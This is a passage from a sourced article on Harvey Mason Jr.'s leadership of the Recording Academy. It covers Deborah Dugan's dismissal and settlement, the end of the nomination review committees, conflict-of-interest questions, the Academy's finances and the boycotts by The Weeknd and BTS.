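The trustees voted to dismiss Dugan on 2 March. In a letter to members, published in MusicRow's *Deborah Dugan Officially Terminated As Recording Academy President/CEO*, the Executive Committee gave as its main reasons the results of the two investigations, her "unwarranted and damaging media campaign," and her "consistent management deficiencies and failures." The committee added that it could not reward her with a lucrative settlement.

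It did not say what the deficiencies were (Dalton, 2020, *Recording Academy fires ousted CEO, citing investigations*). Tammy Hurt, the board's Vice Chair, said the investigation had "overwhelmingly confirmed" complaints from many members of staff. Christine Albert, the Chair Emeritus, said that no single incident had led to the dismissal and that Dugan had shown poor judgment many times, before and after her leave began. A few specifics came from Dugan's lawyers, who wrote that the Academy accused her of hiring consultants and pressing ahead with an office renovation without the board's approval, and of giving confidential information to the media. Dugan said all of this was untrue.

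The Academy's case relied heavily on the investigators' independence. The Executive Committee said the investigators had no previous relationship with the Academy, had interviewed 37 witnesses between them, and could look at any document and speak to anyone they chose. Dugan replied that the inquiry into her allegations was "bogus." She alleged that Proskauer, a law firm that advised the Academy, had handpicked the investigator, although her complaints had included the firm's conduct.

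Both accounts can be true, because an investigator can have no history with the Academy and still owe the assignment to its lawyers. That wouldn't prove bias, but it would be a good reason to want to read the findings. The Academy described in general terms what the investigators had concluded about Dugan's behavior. It dismissed her claims of rigging and corruption as false, but the committee did not explain in its letter what the investigators had found about the legal fees, the payments to board members or the alleged harassment.

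Outside scrutiny was more important because Mason led both the board that dismissed Dugan and the committee she had accused, and he was also doing her job. He told members that the trustees had decided "after weighing all of the evidence," and in the same statement promised a search for a new leader.

### "Gotcha. Thanks Ken"

Dugan filed a supplementary charge with the EEOC on 3 March, the day after her dismissal. It included an email that Ken Ehrlich, the longtime producer of the Grammys telecast, had sent to her and Mason on 24 October 2019, two weeks after the first-round ballot closed.

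The A.V. Club's *Deborah Dugan files new charges that cite an attempt to influence Grammy nominations* published a redacted version of Ehrlich's message. Ehrlich noted that a superstar had done poorly in the nominations for another awards show, and suggested that the star might agree to a "blowout performance" at the Grammys if a particular song was nominated. He mentioned the following week's discussions "in a certain room" about Record, Album and Song of the Year. He also indicated which of two albums would be the better choice, and signed off with "I'm jus sayin."

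According to Billboard, Mason replied, "Gotcha. Thanks Ken."

The email is good evidence that Ehrlich tried to influence the nominations, but much weaker evidence that he succeeded. Mason may have meant that he would pass the request on, or he may have been politely ending the conversation. The charge omitted the names of the star and the song, so outsiders could not check whether the song was nominated. Dugan, who then led the Academy's staff, had received the same email.

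Even so, Mason's reply is hard to reconcile with his January letter, which defended the committees' secrecy as protection from lobbying. Three months earlier, the show's producer had lobbied Mason, the board's chair, directly, and the published reply contains no objection. An Academy spokesperson said the Academy would review the new allegations and "respond in due course." Mason does not appear to have publicly explained his reply.

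The filing also contained messages from others unhappy with the committees. One board member wrote to Dugan and Mason that the committees could "basically pick their own nominees." According to KVIA's *Deborah Dugan levies new allegations after Recording Academy firing*, a Grammy-winning jazz musician told Dugan that artists on the jazz vocal committee had their own recordings up for awards. They left the room for the vote on their own work, she wrote, but rejoined the same colleagues minutes later.

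Her message supports Mason's claim that people had to leave the room, but raises doubts about whether this was enough. Committee members who spoke anonymously to HITS Daily Double said that people rarely if ever left. None of this shows that anyone falsified a result, and some of what Dugan objected to, such as the committees' power to add names, was part of the system. But the messages show that the complaints did not come only from a chief executive fighting for her job, and that Mason had heard at least one from a member of his own board.

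### Arbitration and settlement

Dugan's contract required disputes to be decided by a private arbitrator instead of a court. In February 2020, Mason told the elected leaders that the Academy had begun arbitration and, "in the interest of transparency," had offered to waive the usual confidentiality.

The hearings were due to start in July 2021. In June, Dugan's lawyers accused the Academy of trying to break its promise to hold them in public. The Academy replied that it had agreed only to publish the result and that the hearings had to be closed to protect confidential information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Recording Academy reaches settlement with former CEO Deborah Dugan* (2021). Mason had mentioned no such limit in his memo, and members could reasonably have expected open hearings.

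The two sides settled on 24 June 2021, before the hearings began, and agreed to keep the terms private. Bloomberg Law's *Recording Academy Settles EEOC Retaliation Charge By Former CEO* (2021) reported that the settlement also covered the EEOC charge. HITS Daily Double's *A Grammy Trip Down Memory Lane* later put the payment at $8 million but gave no source, so the figure remains unconfirmed.

As a result, no arbitrator ruled on whether the board had retaliated against Dugan or whether she had mistreated her staff. The Academy never released the investigators' reports, which might have shown how strong the complaints against her were and what came of her own complaints. Mason never had to testify about the one-hour deadline or his reply to Ehrlich. The trustees had chosen him as permanent chief executive while allegations about his own conduct were still awaiting a hearing. His appointment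 took effect on 1 June, more than three weeks before the settlement.

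## The permanent appointment and what he has done with the post

### Sixteen months without pay

Mason was the Academy's interim chief executive for just over sixteen months. The Academy's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *National Academy Of Recording Arts & Sciences Inc*, list his pay as zero for the year to July 2021, which fits the Academy's statement that he did the interim job unpaid.

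He began with the five measures he had announced on the morning of the January 2020 ceremony. In his letter to members, which the Recording Academy published, he promised to hire a diversity officer within 90 days and to set up a fellowship within 120 days that would independently review the Academy's progress. He also promised a yearly fund for organizations that support women in music and a meeting with the diversity task force within 45 days. He recommitted the Academy to all 18 of the task force's recommendations, but with a "deeper exploration" of how members vote. That allowed the Academy to keep postponing ranked-choice voting, the one reform it had not accepted.

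Mason missed his hiring deadline by five days, in the first weeks of the pandemic. The Academy named Valeisha Butterfield Jones, formerly Google's global head of inclusion, on 30 April 2020, according to the Recording Academy's *GLOBAL BUSINESS LEADER TAPPED TO ACCELERATE DIVERSITY AND INCLUSION FOR THE ACADEMY* (2020).

In June the Academy tightened the conflict-of-interest rules for its nomination review committees. Fortune (2020) reported that anyone invited to join one now had to disclose beforehand whether they would benefit from an artist's nomination through financial, family or creative ties. A person with a conflict could not serve that year, and the Academy said anyone who hid a conflict would be barred from future committees.

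Mason told Glickman that autumn that the Academy had stopped asking people with a potential conflict to step out of the room and now kept them out "in the first place." In January he had defended the old practice as a rule with "no exceptions." The new rule dealt with one of Dugan's main complaints, though he never said that she had been right. The Academy still relied on people to report their own conflicts and continued to keep the members' names secret.

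The pandemic took up much of the rest of the year. When concerts stopped, MusiCares, the Academy's charity for music professionals, helped them pay for food, rent and medical care. By May 2021 it had raised and distributed more than $24 million. Later totals vary. In 2025 Mason told the Brunswick Review's Carlton Wilkinson, in *CEO On Record*, that he thought it was more than $30 million, while his Milken Institute biography says more than $40 million. Mason was also interim head of MusiCares, though his part in the fundraising is hard to separate from that of its staff and donors. The Academy meanwhile lobbied Congress to include musicians in its relief packages.

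The Academy also started two groups for its members. The Black Music Collective brings together Black musicians and executives to advise on matters such as awards, voting and staffing. Mason planned a council of about 30 leaders under a group of honorary chairs. The Songwriters & Composers Wing gave people who write music their own section of the membership, as producers and engineers already had.

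### The Weeknd and the end of the review committees

The Canadian singer The Weeknd received no nominations for the 2021 Grammys, although his song "Blinding Lights" had spent longer in the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 than any other song. He called the Grammys corrupt. In March 2021, days before the ceremony, he said he would no longer let his label submit his music "because of the secret committees," as The Independent reported. Mason replied that "we're all disappointed when anyone is upset" and promised "a hard look" at the awards process, including the committees, according to TooFab (2021).

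In Yardbarker's *Recording Academy responds to The Weeknd's decision to boycott the Grammys*, he also said that the committees were only partly responsible, because some of the awards The Weeknd was eligible for had no committee and the voters had passed him over. This is plausible, because members alone chose the nominees in the four pop categories, where "Blinding Lights" would normally have competed. Abolishing the committees would not necessarily have got The Weeknd nominated.

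The trustees nevertheless voted on 30 April 2021 to end the committees in the general and genre categories, starting with the 2022 awards, but kept the craft committees. Members' first-ballot votes now decide the nominees in those general and genre categories. In the invented category described earlier, A, C and E would reach the final ballot, but F, I and L would not.

The board also changed how members vote, to make up for the loss of the specialists. According to the Recording Academy, each member could vote in ten genre categories instead of fifteen, all within three fields (groups of related categories). The change was meant to keep members to the music they know and to discourage bloc voting, in which a group agrees to support the same entries. Boardroom's *The State of the Music Industry* reported that some voters had traded votes under the old system. The Academy also expected more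 than 90% of its members to have requalified by the end of 2021, a process meant to ensure that voters were still making music.

These limits do not apply to Album, Record and Song of the Year or Best New Artist, where everyone can still vote. In those categories, the Academy was counting on a more diverse membership to choose better than its voters had before 1995. Smaller genres also lost the committees that had protected them. Mason told Boardroom in 2022 that the voting limits were an improvement, but added, "I don't think we're done there yet."

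The timing made the vote look like a concession to The Weeknd. Mason denied this in Hypebeast's *GRAMMY Chief Responds to Possible Influence of The Weeknd's Boycott*, saying that a subcommittee had been working on the issue for eight or nine months. That would mean it started in the summer of 2020, before the nominations came out. But when he spoke to Glickman that autumn, he was asking how to make the committees "more effective" and called their work "a sacred responsibility." The review probably came first, but the protest may well have made abolition easier to choose. Mason accepted that The Weeknd's allegations had affected the Academy.

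The Weeknd welcomed the change as an "admission of corruption" but still refused to submit his music, according to Revolt. The Academy had made no such admission. By early 2023, Drake and the duo Silk Sonic were also declining to enter, according to Andscape's *The Grammys needed to change. Meet the man making it happen*. The Weeknd returned to perform at the 2025 ceremony, just after Mason had spoken on stage. The Recording Academy (2025) called his return a sign of "a new era of accountability and integrity." It is good evidence that he and the Academy had made peace, but little evidence about whether the voting had become fairer.

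### How the board chose him

To find Dugan's successor, the board formed a search committee led by John Burk, a record executive and producer, and Leslie Ann Jones, a recording engineer who had chaired the board from 1999 to 2001. The search firm Heidrick & Struggles helped them find and assess candidates. According to the Recording Academy, the committee considered "numerous candidates," and first the committee and then the whole board concluded that none had Mason's combination of skills and experience. The Academy described him as a Grammy-nominated creator, an entrepreneur and "a transformational leader."

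Mason said that he "had not initially expected to be in this position," and according to Boardroom he hesitated because he still wanted to make music. He accepted after talking it over with people close to him. The Academy announced his appointment two weeks after the vote to end the committees.

The board had good reason to keep Mason. He had led the Academy through a pandemic and a public crisis, experience that no outside candidate could offer. That also made it difficult for an outsider to win the job. Mason still chaired the board that was choosing, and his Vice Chair, Tammy Hurt, said it was hard to find anyone who met the standard he had set. In its announcement, the Academy did not name the other candidates or say whether Mason had stayed out of the board's discussions, so the public could not tell how open the competition had been.

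He was the Academy's first Black President/CEO, as the Associated Press reported, and had been its second Black Chair, after Jimmy Jam. He gave up the chair when he took the permanent job, which separated the two posts again, and the trustees elected Hurt to replace him. According to Radio X, this was the first time that none of the four national officers was a white man.

The job now came with a salary. According to ProPublica, Mason was paid $1.37 million in the filing for the year to July 2022 and $1.29 million two years later. Portnow's pay had ranged from $1.17 million to $2.51 million in his last few years, so Mason's is not unusual for the post. The 2022 filing also lists $5.75 million for Dugan, under the name Deborah Szulansky. The payment is probably connected with her settlement, though HITS Daily Double reported $8 million.

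Sources date the start of Mason's leadership to different stages of his appointment. Wilkinson and Andscape use 2020, when he became interim chief. A Recording Academy profile gives May 2021, when his permanent appointment was announced, and his official Academy biography gives June 2021, when it took effect. The tax filings list him as acting chief executive only from March 2020, presumably because Dugan formally held the title until her dismissal that month.

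### The promise about Harvey Mason Media

When the Academy appointed Mason, it said he would "take appropriate steps to prevent any conflict of interest" with Harvey Mason Media, his production company. Cantrell (2021), in *Harvey Mason Jr. Named President/CEO Of Recording Academy*, reported that he was giving up the chair for this reason. But the Academy's statement mentions his leaving the chair separately from these steps, and leaving it would not have prevented a conflict of interest.

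The risk arises because the film studios and record labels that can hire Harvey Mason Media to make music also want Grammys for their soundtracks and artists. A studio might give the company work to please the head of the Academy, or Mason might be tempted to favor a client when the Academy books performers or changes its rules. Even if neither happens, the arrangement could look bad to a competitor.

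The Academy did not say what the "appropriate steps" would be, and it does not appear to have published them since. They may be set out in his contract or in an internal policy. But in 2020 the Academy had told the public exactly what committee members must disclose and what would happen if they didn't. It has given far less detail about its chief executive, who has influence all year.

Mason has kept working in film. Besides the projects described earlier, an online filmography credits him as a producer of *Spinning Gold* (2023) and as executive music producer of *Miraculous: Ladybug & Cat Noir, The Movie* (2023) and *The First Snow of Fraggle Rock* (2025). The filmography, copied from a film database, doesn't show when he did the work or how much time it took. The Academy reports his job there as full-time, at 40 hours a week, according to Civic Intelligence, a website that reproduces tax-filing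 data.

The two roles also overlap in public. In October 2021 the Academy released an inclusion rider, a contract requirement meant to bring more diverse workers into every level of the Grammys' production. The portrait of Mason that accompanied the report in the Daily Herald (2021) was taken in his company's studios. Harvey Mason Media's *About Us* also introduces its founder to potential clients as the CEO of the Recording Academy. A strict policy would probably have kept the title off the company's sales material, though its use there doesn't prove that it has brought in any work.

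None of this shows that he has misused the post. The Academy's tax filings contain a flag for business with insiders, their relatives or their companies, but ProPublica's summary does not identify the people involved. The flag also appears for the year to July 2019, almost all of it before Mason became Chair, so it isn't evidence against him. His last Grammy nomination was in 2019, so he has not been nominated while running the Academy, although it is unclear whether he is barred from entering. No one seems to have made a prominent public accusation that he used the job to help his company. However, outsiders cannot verify that the safeguards work.

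### Staff, members and money

Mason reorganized the Academy's management within three months of his permanent appointment. Butterfield Jones and Panos Panay, an executive at Berklee College of Music, became co-presidents on 16 August 2021, and Mason's title changed from President/CEO to CEO, according to the Recording Academy (2021). Butterfield Jones oversaw membership, awards, advocacy and diversity, while Panay was responsible for bringing in revenue. The co-presidency has since ended, and Panay is now President.

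Mason has responded to complaints about the awards mainly by changing who votes. He told Boardroom that if anyone feels underrepresented in the awards, the cause is "exclusively" underrepresentation among the voters. "Exclusively" is too strong, since he had said himself that committees were partly responsible for The Weeknd's omission, and categories and eligibility rules also matter. But with the committees gone, members have more influence over the results than they used to.

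The Academy's membership has also grown. Boardroom reported about 24,000 members in 2022, of whom roughly 12,000 could vote. In July 2026 Mason cited 15,000 voters, and the Recording Academy's *About The Grammy Organization* now gives a total of 30,000 members. Of the 2,700 people who joined in June 2021, 48% were women and 32% were Black. The Recording Academy (2020) set a target of adding 2,500 women voters by 2025, and it announced in 2024 that it had passed that number. Because the target was not a share of the electorate, the Academy could meet it while men remained a large majority.

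Women led the main categories when the nominations for the 2027 awards came out on 16 November 2026. The British singer RAYE had the most nominations, with 11, according to *RAYE and Rosalía lead the 2027 Grammy nominations* (Cills, 2026). This contrasts sharply with the 2018 ceremony that led to Portnow's "step up" remark. But one year's nominations also depend on who released music that year, so they don't establish that the new voters caused the change.

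The Academy's finances are less encouraging. Revenue rose from $73.7 million in the year to July 2021, during the pandemic, to $107.1 million in the year to July 2024. Spending rose faster, and the Academy ran deficits of $12.1 million and $14.7 million in the last two of those years. Its net assets fell from $117.1 million to $80.7 million between 2021 and 2024. Some of the loss could reflect deliberate investment in new programs, and the Academy had also run a deficit in the year Mason took over, but it could not sustain losses of this size indefinitely.

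The television contract is especially important because, as Mason told Boardroom, the Grammys show "is what drives revenue" and the money from CBS paid for the Academy's other programs. In October 2024 the Academy and Disney, which owns ABC, announced a ten-year agreement to move the ceremony to ABC after more than fifty years on CBS. The first ABC broadcast is due in February 2027.

Since 2023 the Academy's rules have allowed only human creators to win Grammys, but a recording made partly with AI can compete if the human contribution is meaningful. Masters of Scale's *What the Grammys reveal about music today* describes the position as "Grammy eligible… for now." Mason supports legal protection against unauthorized copies of people's voices and likenesses, including the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025. He told Wilkinson that musicians should learn to use AI but need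 "some legislation or some guardrails."

### BTS and the Asian pop category

In June 2026 the Academy announced five new categories, including one for Asian pop performance, which covers pop from Korea, Japan, China and elsewhere in Asia. On 29 July the seven members of the Korean group BTS said they would not enter their comeback album, *ARIRANG*, or any of its songs for the 2027 awards. They wrote that they wanted people to hear their music for what it was "rather than being divided by region or language." BTS had been nominated five times without winning. Some fans saw the new category as a racial barrier, according to Z95.5's *The Recording Academy CEO responds to BTS decision not to submit* (2026).

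Mason answered the same day. He said he was "saddened" but that, as a music creator, he understood and respected the decision. He wrote that the category was there to recognize more artists, "never to divide," and that entering it did not stop anyone from competing for Album, Record or Song of the Year. Ray (2026) also reported his defense in *Grammys CEO Defends Asian Pop Category After BTS Boycott*.

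He was right about the rules, but even if nothing prevents voters from choosing a Korean group in both categories, they may start to treat the Asian category as its natural place and overlook it elsewhere. Three of BTS's nominations had been for best pop duo or group performance, in competition with Western acts. If voters began to overlook Asian artists in categories like that one, the additional category would give those artists more awards but make them less likely to win the most prestigious ones.

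Mason had described a similar problem a year earlier. He told Wilkinson that the Academy had expanded into a separate Latin Academy because honoring Latin artists in only "one or two categories" would have been "disrespectful," and that he could imagine the same expansion for other kinds of music. His answer to too little recognition was more categories and perhaps eventually a separate academy, whereas BTS wanted voters to judge its music alongside everyone else's.
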